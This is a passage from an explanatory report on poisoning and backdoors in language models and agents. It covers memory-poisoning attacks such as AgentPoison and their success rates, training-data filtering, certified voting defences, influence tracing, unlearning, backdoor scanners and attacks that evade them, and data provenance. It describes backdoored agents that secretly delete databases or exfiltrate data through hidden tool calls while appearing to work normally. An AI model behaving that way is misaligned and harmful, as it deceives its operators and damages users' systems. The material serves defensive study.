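Suppose each list has only two numbers, and the software scores a match by the dot product of the two lists. Ordinary notes are near (1, 0.1), and an attacker has added a note at (0.1, 1). For an ordinary request at (1, 0.2), an ordinary note scores 1 + 0.02 = 1.02 and the attacker's note scores 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the attacker's note stays out of the prompt. If a trigger moves the request to (0.1, 1), the ordinary note scores 0.2 and the attacker's note scores 1.01, so the attacker's note now ranks first. Its rank depends on how closely it matches the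 request and little on its share of the store, so adding a thousand more ordinary notes near (1, 0.1) wouldn't displace it.

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) used this principle to build an attack. They searched for triggers that would move any request into a separate region containing only poisoned entries. They tested the attack on agents for driving, answering questions and handling health records. On average, the agents retrieved and used the poisoned entries more than 80 per cent of the time, although less than 0.1 per cent of the memory was poisoned. The attack hardly affected ordinary requests.

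In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran AgentPoison and six other attacks on newer models. In the coding task, the attacker wanted the agent to do something destructive, such as delete a database, while appearing to write correct code. In the driving task, the attacker wanted an unsafe manoeuvre, and in the question task, a wrong answer. The table gives AgentPoison's success rates for four of the models.

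| Model | Coding | Answering questions | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.5% | 28.5% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.5% | 37.9% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.4% | 57.3% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 84.5% | 45.2% | 82.9% |

A stronger model was not reliably safer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the attack best when answering questions and driving, but did worse than any other model in the table when coding. It also completed 85.4 per cent of the coding tasks while under attack, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would have noticed nothing. In a web-shopping task, the attack succeeded 86.7 per cent of the time against Gemini 3 Flash but less than 10 per cent of the time against the other three models tested. With results this uneven, an operator can't infer an agent's safety in one job from its safety in another.

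Feng and colleagues also recorded how often a planted trigger persisted through an agent's later steps. With a GPT model, the trigger persisted in 78 per cent of attacks on memory, 60 per cent of attacks on tools and 44 per cent of attacks on planning. An agent writes what it retrieves into its working record and rereads that record at the next step, so a poisoned note has several chances to influence the agent.

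The experiments changed the agent's memory directly, so these rates apply only once the poison is in place. The researchers classify AgentPoison as an attack that requires inside knowledge of the system. An outsider would first have to get a note into someone else's store and then predict how the software would rank it. How hard that is depends on the product. If an agent stores only what its owner types, outsiders have little opportunity. If it summarises incoming email or support tickets into a store that all of a company's agents share, anyone who can send a message can at least try.

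An agent's memory is easier to repair than its weights. An operator can read and search the notes, record who or what wrote each one, delete a bad one and restore an earlier copy. Nobody can remove a single lesson from a model's weights in this way. But far more people can write to memory, and they can do so after the developer has finished testing. Preference raters have at least signed a contract, whereas an agent's notes may summarise a web page written by anyone, and usually no one reads the summary before the agent relies on it.

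Deleting a poisoned note doesn't necessarily remove its effects. The agent may have used it to write other notes, which look like the agent's own work and don't mention the original source. Finding those notes requires a record of which notes the agent had read when it wrote each new one. If the developer has meanwhile used the agent's sessions as demonstrations for the next model, the poisoned note may also have affected that model's weights, and deleting notes won't reverse that.

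## Filtering, tracing and removing harmful training data

A poisoned document is easiest to deal with before training, when developers can still delete it. Developers already discard most of the data they collect, but their usual filters look for duplicates and poor writing, so they can miss poisoned documents that are original and well written.

### Three kinds of filter

A rule-based filter checks for features that a programmer can list in advance, such as a banned web address or a forbidden word. It is fast and predictable, but anyone who knows the rules can evade it. A classifier learns from labelled examples of wanted and unwanted text, then gives each new document a score. The developer discards documents that score above a chosen threshold. The classifier can recognise a banned idea expressed in new words if the idea resembles something in its examples.

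An anomaly filter needs no examples of bad text because it measures how far a document differs from the rest of the corpus, for instance by its perplexity under a language model. Such a filter should catch the random tokens in Souly and colleagues' gibberish poison. It would probably miss the technical prose that Hu and colleagues used to plant a command, and it would flag some harmless text, including chemical formulas and pages in rare languages. All these filters rely on a document's content, so they would also miss the lists of numbers that transmitted a teacher model's preference to its student.

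### How much a filter has to catch

A filter's recall is the share of poisoned documents it catches. Suppose an attacker plants 10,000 documents and 250 are enough, as in the gibberish experiment. The filter must let through fewer than 250, so its recall must exceed

1 − 250 / 10,000 = 97.5 per cent

If an attacker needs 250 documents to get through and plants 10,000, a filter that catches 95 per cent of them leaves 500, twice as many as the attacker needs. If the attacker plants 100,000, the filter has to catch 99.75 per cent just to bring the number down to 250. A filter that catches 95 per cent does make the attacker write 20 times as much, or 5,000 documents to get 250 through. That is a lot of work by hand, but much less with a language model.

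A filter's recall can also fall suddenly, because an attacker who finds one wording that passes can produce thousands of documents like it. A developer who measures 99 per cent recall on known poison therefore learns little about how much of the next attack the filter will catch.

The false-alarm rate is the share of good documents that the filter discards. If 250 poisoned documents are hidden among a billion and the rate is 0.1 per cent, the filter discards about a million good ones. Even if it also catches all 250 poisoned ones, only about one discarded document in 4,000 is poisoned.

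Losing a million documents out of a billion hardly matters unless most of them concern one subject or come from one small language. Ordinary quality filters discard far more. Human review of a million documents is impractical, because a person reading a thousand a day would need almost three years. A developer can delete them all automatically, but won't find out that way whether there was an attack.

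A filter's recall means little without its false-alarm rate. The filters used to build Dolma 3 removed most of Graf and colleagues' poisoned comments, but they removed ordinary comments at almost the same rate.

### Removing a known subject

Filtering works much better when the developer knows what to look for. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, and tried to keep them from learning about biological threats by filtering the training data. They measured what the models knew with a public set of questions on related but harmless biology.

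A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers that experts had selected. Any document containing two or more of these terms counted as suspect. The strictest filter discarded every suspect document, removing 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.4 per cent of the midtraining documents. A less strict filter passed suspect documents to a classifier, which cleared many of them, and removed only about 5 per cent of the midtraining documents. Building and running this filter took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

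| Training data | Threat-related biology, multiple choice | Threat-related biology, options hidden | Average on four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Term list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the model couldn't see the alternative answers, filtering lowered its score to about 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. The higher multiple-choice scores may partly reflect test-taking tricks. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original question set, and the researchers had removed only some of the questions a model could guess in such ways.

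O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted relearning the subject through 10,000 updates, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred.

The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when it was in the prompt. For example, they answered questions about a paper well when given its abstract. An agent with a search tool can find such abstracts itself, so removing a subject from its training data does not stop it from using that knowledge. No defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. The researchers also added documents with deliberately false biology to the training data, but this often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the documents still taught them the vocabulary.

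O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge that a model can get only from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. They cite studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour. Tice and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since removing documents about AI improved their model's choices less than adding good examples did.

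Poisoned data is harder to filter out than biology papers. The experts could supply thousands of examples of the papers to remove, and the scientists who wrote those papers weren't trying to disguise them. The biology filter could also miss some papers, because a model doesn't learn virology from just a few, whereas a few hundred poisoned documents may be enough to create a backdoor.

### A guarantee by majority vote

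Some defences accept that poison will get in and limit what it can do. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe one that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It is designed for classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels, and works as follows:

1. A fixed formula, called a hash function, assigns each training example to one of k parts. The formula uses only the example itself, so adding one example can't move any of the others.
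2. The developer trains k separate models, one on each part.
3. To classify a new input, every model votes, and the label with the most votes wins.

One added or deleted example changes the contents of one part, and therefore at most one model and one vote. Suppose 100 models vote 60 to 40 that a message is harmless. Each vote an attacker changes takes one from the leader and gives one to the other side, so the lead of 20 shrinks by two. After nine changes the vote is 51 to 49 and the answer stands. After ten it is 50 to 50, and the tie-breaking rule decides. The number of additions or deletions that provably can't change the answer is

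(60 − 40) / 2 = 10

if ties go to the leader, and 9 if they go to the other side. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, and may affect two parts.

The guarantee doesn't depend on what the poison contains or how clever the attacker is. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't work on a model trained without poison.

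Splitting the data this way lowers accuracy, because each model trains on only one k-th of it. Levine and Feizi measured the trade-off on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories.

| Images | Parts (k) | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Additions or deletions that at least half of the test answers provably withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
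| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

On the digits, 3,000 models trained on about 20 images each were inaccurate alone, but their combined vote was accurate. Splitting the photographs into more parts weakened the models so much that the guarantee shrank as well.

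The numbers are much worse for a language model. Even a unanimous vote of k models can withstand at most k/2 changes, so a guarantee against 250 poisoned documents needs at least 500 models. Splitting Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens among 500 models would leave about 12 billion each, the amount Souly and colleagues gave a model with 600 million weights. Training on these small shares wouldn't multiply the total cost of training, but making each model as capable as one trained on the full corpus would take 500 corpora of that size and 500 full training runs. All 500 models would also have to run for every answer. Because an agent writes free text, the models would have to vote on one token at a time, and one overturned vote could change everything that follows.

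Later work has improved the method without removing this problem. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each example to train several models, chosen by a fixed rule. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its unproven conjecture holds, both methods come within a constant factor of the best possible defence when used with the most data-efficient learner. There would then be little hope of a much better guarantee of the same kind.

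Voting looks more practical when a developer takes a model they already trust and trains it further on a small dataset. Levine and Feizi tested a version that defends against attackers who can change only the labels. All its models learn from the same unlabelled images. With the labelled data split into 1,000 parts, it classified 89.0 per cent of the photographs correctly, and at least half of the answers could withstand 392 changed labels. A developer might similarly train many small classifiers on separate parts of a safety dataset, all starting from one pretrained model. The guarantee would then cover the safety dataset but not the pretraining data.

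### Tracing behaviour back to data

Once a model misbehaves, its developer will want to know which data was responsible. Influence functions estimate how an answer would change if one training document had counted for slightly more or less. They start from the gradient product used earlier to explain how a document changes other answers, and add a correction:

influence of x on q ≈ ∇L(q) · H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

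H is a table that records how quickly the gradient over the whole training set changes as each weight moves. A weight with a large entry is one that the rest of the data holds firmly in place, so a single document can't shift it far. In the earlier example, the Eiffel Tower sentence had the gradient (2, 1) and the airport question had (1, 1), which gave a product of 3. If the rest of the data holds the first weight four times as firmly as the second, the first term is divided by four:

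(2 × 1) / 4 + (1 × 1) / 1 = 1.5

The sentence now counts for half as much as the plain product suggested.

For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. They also need a gradient for every document they want to compare. *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the estimates become unstable when a model goes through several learning phases with different data and objectives, as agents do. Redundant poison may also cause problems, because if a backdoor needs 250 documents and 300 support it, removing any one of them changes nothing.

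Text matching is simpler. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of the institute's open models for long word-for-word matches with a model's answer and shows the documents that contain them. This could work well on a backdoor like Hu and colleagues' once someone has seen it triggered, because the command the agent runs also appears in the poisoned documents. But a match doesn't prove that a document caused the answer, since the same sentence may appear on thousands of pages. Searching for exact wording also misses a belief that the model's answer expresses in different words from the training data. And it requires the full training data, which most commercial developers keep secret.

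Mo and colleagues instead train the model to identify the sources of its answers. They give each dataset a tag and train the model on every example in two forms, once as usual and once with a debug marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. In normal use the model only answers, but when a developer adds the marker, it also gives a dataset tag after the answer. The researchers describe the marker as working like a backdoor trigger planted by the developer.

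The tests used two models with about 8 billion weights and five datasets, covering invented authors, medical questions, common misconceptions, harmful requests and hazardous knowledge. The models named the right dataset for 95.9 and 95.7 per cent of new questions on average. A separate classifier with 1 billion weights, trained on the same data, scored 98.0 and 98.6 per cent. Matching answers by their longest shared sequence of words scored about 94 per cent.

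These datasets are easy to tell apart by subject, so the model could score highly just by recognising a medical question, for example, without tracking where it learned the answer. Mo and colleagues tried to rule this out by turning two datasets into multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers. The outside methods failed because a single letter gave them almost nothing to match. The model's tags stayed accurate, but it could still have used the question, which usually reveals the subject. In a harder test, answers drew on two sources. The researchers sampled ten outputs per question and counted a success if both correct tags appeared somewhere among them, without penalising wrong ones. By this measure, the models succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time.

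A poisoned source might defeat this method in several ways, though nobody has measured this because the study included no poisoned data. Mo and colleagues warn of tag spoofing, in which someone fine-tunes a model to give false tags. An attacker who can't touch the tags could write poison in the style of a respected dataset, and a model that identifies sources by resemblance might then attribute the poison to that dataset. The simplest way is to hide among honest contributors. If 250 poisoned pages enter through Common Crawl, a correct tag would name only Common Crawl, which supplied three quarters of Olmo 3's pretraining data. Mo and colleagues did separate 199 invented authors within one dataset, but say it is unclear whether the method could handle millions of overlapping sources.

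All these methods also need a bad answer to start from, so they can help explain a backdoor that someone has triggered but can't alert a developer to one that has stayed dormant.

### Repairing a model

Retraining without the harmful data is the most reliable way to repair a model. If the poisoned data was in a small fine-tuning set, the developer can return to the model saved before that phase and redo the fine-tuning in hours or days, but if it was scattered through the pretraining data, the developer may have to start over. In both cases, someone has to identify the poisoned documents first, and any model that has learned from the poisoned model's outputs needs checking too.

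Continued training on clean data takes less computation but, as the earlier experiments showed, is unreliable. Machine unlearning instead trains the finished model to lose a particular piece of knowledge or behaviour while keeping everything else. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 95 publications on data provenance and related subjects in *Tracing the Data Trail* and concluded that there is not yet a general way to erase someone's data from a trained model.

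Knowledge removed by unlearning often comes back. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with one that had learned the biology and then gone through circuit breaking. This method trains an add-on that scrambles the model's internal activity when the model processes harmful material and preserves that activity otherwise. At first the two approaches worked about equally well. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on Wikipedia articles that weren't about biothreats. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The knowledge had apparently remained in the circuit-broken model's weights, and routine training made it accessible again. However, circuit breaking stopped models from using harmful passages in the prompt, which filtering did not, so the two methods work better together.

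Another problem with unlearning a backdoor is that the developer usually doesn't know the trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tests a workaround on Qwen3-8B agents. The defender plants a second, known backdoor in the suspect model, then trains the model to behave normally when the known trigger appears, and hopes this also removes the unknown backdoor.

Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the original in about 56 per cent of 115 experiments. In some of the others, the original trigger survived but now set off the defender's planted action. Unlearning the planted backdoor then removed most of what was left. The original attack succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time in 21 of 22 cases when the model learned to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when it learned to point out the trigger and refuse. Planting another backdoor was less effective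 in models that already had up to four, erasing only about 36 per cent of the existing backdoors.

This is encouraging for agents, but the attackers and defenders chose their triggers from the same short list of types, such as place names and languages. When both triggers were of the same type, planting the defenders' trigger always disabled the original attack. A real attacker might use a type the defender has never considered. The researchers also found traces of the old trigger in the middle layers of a cleaned model, although its behaviour was normal. They did not establish whether later training could reconnect those traces to the attack. Given the results with circuit breaking, a developer should repeat the tests after every further round of training.

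*LLM Forensics* (2026) suggests that a repair might fail because it removes the features that recognise a trigger, which are not necessarily those that control the behaviour. The study examined models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched language when a prompt contained a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the behaviour. Disabling certain other features did suppress it.

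### Scanning finished models for backdoors

Many developers start from a model that someone else trained and never see the data it was trained on. Ordinary malware scanners are of little use against poisoned weights because, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, a backdoored model contains no malicious code.

Microsoft has built a scanner that tries to recover a backdoor's trigger. It runs the suspect model under 510 text-generation settings and uses the fact that trigger tokens tend to draw an unusual share of attention, the mechanism by which the model weighs earlier tokens. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. When the planted behaviour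 was insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18, since 0.8^13 ≈ 0.055. The false-alarm rate matters when scanning a large public collection. If 10 of 10,000 models have backdoors, a scanner with 88 per cent recall and a false-alarm rate of only 1 per cent finds about 9 of them but also wrongly flags about 100 clean models.

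*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for the trigger without running the model. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of the fine-tuned suspect and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are almost useless on their own, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares each score with the scores from about five clean fine-tuned versions. For example, a token that scores 50 in the suspect is only half a standard deviation above normal if the clean models average 48 with a standard deviation of 4. A token that scores 12 is eight standard deviations above normal if the clean models average 4 with a standard deviation of 1, so it goes to the top of the list of candidate tokens.

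In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, the top token was part of the trigger. Khilar then built attacks on the method. When the attacker's training objective penalised high values of the scanner's own statistic, the method failed every time, while the backdoor still worked perfectly and ordinary accuracy stayed the same. The tests used an artificial task and models with well under a billion weights. The method also needs a clean base model for comparison, so it can't find a backdoor planted during that model's pretraining.

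Results elsewhere have been weaker. Khilar reports that in a public competition to recover triggers, gradient-based methods found only about 16 per cent of them, roughly the same as a baseline that sampled sentences at random. Another method used only the weights of add-ons to classify them as clean or poisoned. It separated them perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but did little better than chance at 7 billion.

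Scanners may also find phrases close in meaning to a trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method whose top-ranked phrases on one public backdoored model were of this kind, and none of them set off the backdoor. They would give an auditor a useful clue, but someone who tried only those phrases would conclude that the model was safe.

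Mathematicians have proved that some backdoors are undetectable, even for an auditor who holds all the weights. Khilar notes that these proofs concern particular kinds of network and assume an attacker who sets the weights directly. An attacker who can only supply training data must rely on ordinary training to teach the model its trigger. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that an auditor with the weights can reconstruct any trigger the model can learn this way. If that is right, an auditor has a better chance of finding a backdoor planted through poisoned data than one a hostile publisher set directly in the weights, though the argument doesn't provide a scanner that works on large models.

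A test that reads only what an agent writes to the user can miss a backdoor that acts through tool calls. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoored agent that gives the same visible answer whether or not the trigger is present, but when it is present, the agent also makes a hidden tool call that sends data out. An operator can catch this by checking every tool call as the agent makes it, which requires neither the weights nor the training data. The model's internal activity may also give a warning. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple probes could detect when test models were about to misbehave, even without information about the trigger. They scored above 99 per cent on a scale where chance is 50. However, researchers had planted the backdoors in those models for the purpose, and a probe of this kind gives a warning only once the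 trigger is present.

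## Proving where training data came from

A developer who can't reliably recognise poisoned text can still keep evidence of where each document came from and what happened to it before training. Suppose a company is building an agent to answer pharmacists' questions. It collects 10 million pages about medicines, including the hospital leaflet with the misprinted dose. It then cleans the pages, adds some questions and answers written by a model, and fine-tunes an existing model on the result. The company can record each step with a different tool, and outsiders can later check the records.

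### Hashes and signatures

When a page arrives, the company computes its cryptographic hash, a checksum that can detect deliberate forgery as well as accidental changes. SHA-256, a common formula, always gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. A simpler checksum that added up the digits in a leaflet would miss a change from 50 milligrams to 5, because the lost digit is a zero. Cryptographers design hash formulas so that nobody can find a change that leaves the hash the same. Even someone free to choose both files would have to try about 2^128 (3.4 × 10^38) files to find two with the same hash, which would take about 10^19 years at a trillion files a second.

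The company can publish one hash instead of 10 million. It hashes the 10 million in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. That hash changes if any page changes. To prove that the leaflet is in the collection, the company needs to show only the leaflet and 24 other hashes, one for each level of pairing.

The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance advises publishers of web datasets to attach a hash to every item, and downloaders to discard anything that doesn't match. That works for a published list of images. Pages that a crawler collects from the open web have no trusted original to compare with, and legitimate pages change all the time, so the company's hashes can only detect changes made after collection. If a spammer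 posted a comment with a false dose the day before the crawler came, the page would still match its hash.

A hash doesn't show who supplied a file either, because an impostor who replaces the leaflet can publish a new hash beside it. A digital signature solves this by linking the hash to a secret that only the signer holds. RSA, a widely used method, works as follows, here with numbers far too small for real use. The hospital publishes the numbers 3 and 33 as its public key and keeps 7 as its private key. If the leaflet's hash is 4, the hospital computes

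signature = 4^7 mod 33 = 16

where "mod 33" means the remainder after division by 33. Anyone can check the signature with the public key:

16^3 mod 33 = 4

The result matches the leaflet's hash, so the signature is valid. If someone edits the leaflet, its hash changes and the old signature no longer matches. To forge a new one, an attacker would have to work out the private key, which requires splitting 33 into 3 × 11. That is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to split the numbers in real use, which have 600 or more digits. A large enough quantum computer could do it, which is why the NSA recommends newer methods that should resist one.

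The company still has to know that the public key belongs to the hospital. It usually relies on a certificate authority, an organisation that checks who owns a key and signs a statement linking the key to its owner. Anyone who steals the private key can sign anything in the hospital's name. A valid signature makes a source easier to hold to account but doesn't guarantee that it is honest, since a propaganda site could also sign every article it publishes.

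### Ingredients and processing steps

A manifest, or bill of materials, lists what went into a product. CycloneDX, a manifest format originally designed for software, has a version for machine learning, which RAND's *Data Provenance* lists among the available tools. The company's manifest could give each dataset's version, supplier, licence and hash, and name the model the company started from. If researchers later find poison in one release of a forum archive, the company can check whether it used that release.

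But the company writes the manifest itself and can leave things out, deliberately or unknowingly. The base model may have come without a list of its training data. As Hohensinner and colleagues point out, training on text from a model with undisclosed sources adds a second layer of uncertainty, so the manifest should also name the model that wrote the questions and answers.

Each content credential applies to a single item, such as a photograph. The creator's software records who made the item, how, and with what edits, and cryptographically binds this record to the file. The NSA recommends content credentials for tracking provenance, but notes that they can't establish whether the content is true. They are most common for images, video and audio. An ordinary comment on a web page has none, so the company can infer very little from a missing credential.

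Cleaning creates another gap in the record. Once the company has stripped out menus and removed duplicates, the files no longer match the hashes it took at collection. It can close the gap by recording hashes of each step's input, program and output, signed by whoever ran the step. The output hash of one step must then match the input hash of the next. An auditor with the data can remove the duplicates again and check that the result matches the recorded hash. If a language model rewrote the pages, a second run may produce different text, so the auditor may be able to confirm only who ran the step and which model they used.

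The NSA advises organisations to keep such records in a signed database that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. A revised document becomes a new entry, signed by the person who revised it. Before each training run, the company checks the database's certificate, and if the check fails, it stops the run and audits the whole database. The guidance also asks for signatures on fine-tuning data and human feedback. These measures should reveal an employee or intruder who alters a dose in storage, unless that person also controls the signing keys.

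### Proving what a model was trained on

None of these records proves that the company trained its model on the data it listed. It could sign a perfect manifest for one dataset and train on another. The finished weights don't prove which dataset it used either, because, as Hohensinner and colleagues note, nothing in them refers back to the training documents.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) look for ways a developer could convince an auditor of what data a model was trained on. An ideal test would almost always pass an honest developer and almost always catch a dishonest one, even one with plenty of time and computing power. The researchers don't claim to have built such a test, but they offer practical checks that together caught the attacks they tried.

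The developer gives the auditor the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The auditor repeats only a few segments between checkpoints, because a government that repeated the entire run for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. The results never match exactly, because of small random differences in how the hardware calculates. If a segment moved the weights by a distance of 10, and the repeat ends 0.2 away from the developer's checkpoint, the error is about 2 per cent. The auditor compares this error with the differences between honest repeats.

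A dishonest developer might try to prepare a false history that leads to the real model. The simplest version would claim that training happened to start from the finished weights. Another would arrange or invent documents so that their gradients push the weights in the desired direction. Choi and colleagues block both by making the data itself determine the starting weights and the order of the documents. The developer hashes every document, then hashes all those hashes together with a short random number:

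seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here H is the hash formula, d₁ to dₙ are the documents and r is the random number. A public program turns the seed into the starting weights and the order. Changing one character in one document changes the seed, and therefore the starting weights and the order. This means the developer can't design documents to suit starting weights or an order chosen in advance.

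The auditor also needs a way to check segments that takes little computation and doesn't require repeating them. Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. They measure how much the model's prediction of each sampled document improves over the segment, compared with its improvement on documents held out of training. If the developer invented a checkpoint, the expected improvement is missing.

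The same measurement can show whether the developer skipped some of the declared data. The auditor finds the score that separates the lowest tenth of held-out documents from the rest, then counts how many of the segment's documents fall below it. Suppose that only 1 per cent of the documents the model really trained on do. If the developer secretly skipped half the segment, the share is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%

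The auditor divides by the 10 per cent expected for held-out documents, gets 0.55, and concludes that the developer skipped at most about 55 per cent. This doesn't prove that anything is missing, but the auditor can use it to identify segments worth repeating.

The main experiments used GPT-2, a small model with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens with 18 checkpoints. The researchers tried joining two training runs into one false history, and inventing checkpoints to smooth over the join. Unusually large changes in the weights exposed the join, and the invented checkpoints lacked the jump in prediction. These new checks used 1 per cent of the data and 1.3 per cent as much computing as the training. Repeating suspicious segments takes more computing, and the auditor needs hardware that can run them.

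Undeclared data is harder to detect, because the auditor can't test documents that nobody has disclosed. When Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one segment, the prediction test didn't detect it. But the weights changed by an unusually large amount, and repeating the segment confirmed that the developer's account was false. If a developer hides data in half of 100 segments, an auditor who repeats five at random will miss all of the altered ones only about 3 per cent of the time. If only one segment is altered, the auditor will miss it 95 per cent of the time, unless the change in the weights reveals it.

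The researchers say their method can't yet detect small additions, including those that plant backdoors. Each of their segments had about 490 million tokens, and the smallest addition they tested was 5 per cent, or about 25 million tokens. Souly and colleagues reliably made their models produce gibberish with 420,000 tokens of poison, about a sixtieth of the smallest addition tested. The prediction test also seems to get weaker near the end of training, when developers use their midtraining data.

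Even a perfect protocol would not protect the pharmacy company from data poisoned by outsiders. If a hostile comment was already in the declared dataset, the auditor would correctly confirm that the model had trained on it. These checks are mainly useful against a dishonest developer or supplier. They also don't cover reinforcement learning, because the model produces that data as it learns, so nobody can specify it in advance. This is a large gap for agents, since the K2 Team spent more than a third of its flagship model's post-training time on reinforcement learning.

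Confidentiality is another obstacle. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public data trust that would check whether a developer had used only the trust's data, but concedes that the checker must decrypt the model's weights. It suggests that the trust do this itself or hire outsiders who are legally bound to secrecy. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes a wider system for monitoring large training runs, expects developers to refuse to reveal their data, weights and settings. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a computer cluster that both parties trust and that is isolated from outside networks. The full data would stay on the cluster, and the auditor would receive only hashes.

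### Letting the hardware vouch for the run

Hardware attestation would replace most of this repetition with a statement signed by the processor. Some processors can run a program in a secure enclave, which isolates it even from the machine's owner. The processor hashes the program and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. In principle, an enclave could certify that a particular training program read a dataset with a given hash and produced weights with a given hash. Nvidia has sold graphics processors with such features since the H100 generation.

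An outsider then has to trust the manufacturer, the design of the enclave and the training program inside it. A large training run also spreads across thousands of chips, so the attestation would have to cover all of them and the connections between them. The NSA recommends secure enclaves for keeping data private and unaltered during processing, but it doesn't present them as proof of what a model learned.

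Physical access is a particular weakness of attestation, because the developer under investigation may own the machines. In the TEE.fail attack, demonstrated in 2025, academic researchers recorded traffic between a server's processor and its memory and recovered the keys that some Intel processors use to sign attestations. Someone with such a key can sign false statements that look genuine. Attestation is therefore more convincing when an independent party runs the data centre. Like the other methods, it can confirm only which data went in, not whether that data was poisoned.

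### What audits and disclosures reveal

Dataset records are often poor even when nobody is trying to deceive. In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly for fine-tuning. It found popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70 per cent of them, and more than half of the licence labels contained errors. The audit examined legal permission and credit, not poisoning. But a licence is one of the simplest facts to record, so these errors suggest the sites may also be unreliable about who wrote the data or how it was altered.

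The group's 2024 audit examined 14,000 web domains that supply major training datasets. Within about a year, site owners had told crawlers to avoid the sources of at least 5 per cent of the text in C4, a widely used web dataset. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the figure was at least 28 per cent. Developers who respect these requests therefore lose a larger share of the well-maintained web than of the rest. The restrictions protect site owners' interests, but they may also mean that a larger share of the remaining data comes from people nobody can hold to account.

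Outsiders can search Olmo 3's published training data for poisoned examples, but large commercial developers disclose much less. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), OpenAI's public summary lists broad sources, such as public material, partner data, contributions from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives around 2018 as the start of collection. The summary covers OpenAI's systems as a group, so a reader can't tell which data went into which model. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, also describes its data in broad categories.

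If a customer learns that a forum archive was poisoned, they couldn't use either summary to find out whether a model had trained on it. More detail would help that customer, but it could also help an attacker choose where to publish poisoned data. One compromise would be to give auditors a full manifest and the public a summary, which is roughly how financial audits work.

### Duties to disclose and duties to secure

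Disclosing what is in a dataset and protecting it are separate legal duties, and so far most of the rules in force concern disclosure. A developer can publish an accurate summary of a badly poisoned dataset, and can also protect a dataset well without revealing anything about it.

| Measure | What it asks for | Who it covers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's training-data law | A public summary of the data | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | In force since January 2026; under challenge in court |
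| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | A public summary of the data | Providers of general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Management of data quality, including a record of its origin | Providers of high-risk systems | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Security, including measures against data poisoning where appropriate | Providers of high-risk systems | Starts on the same dates |
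| NSA guidance | Hashes, signatures, provenance records and other protections | Organisations that use AI | Voluntary for most |
| NIST taxonomy | Common terms for attacks and defences | Anyone | Voluntary |

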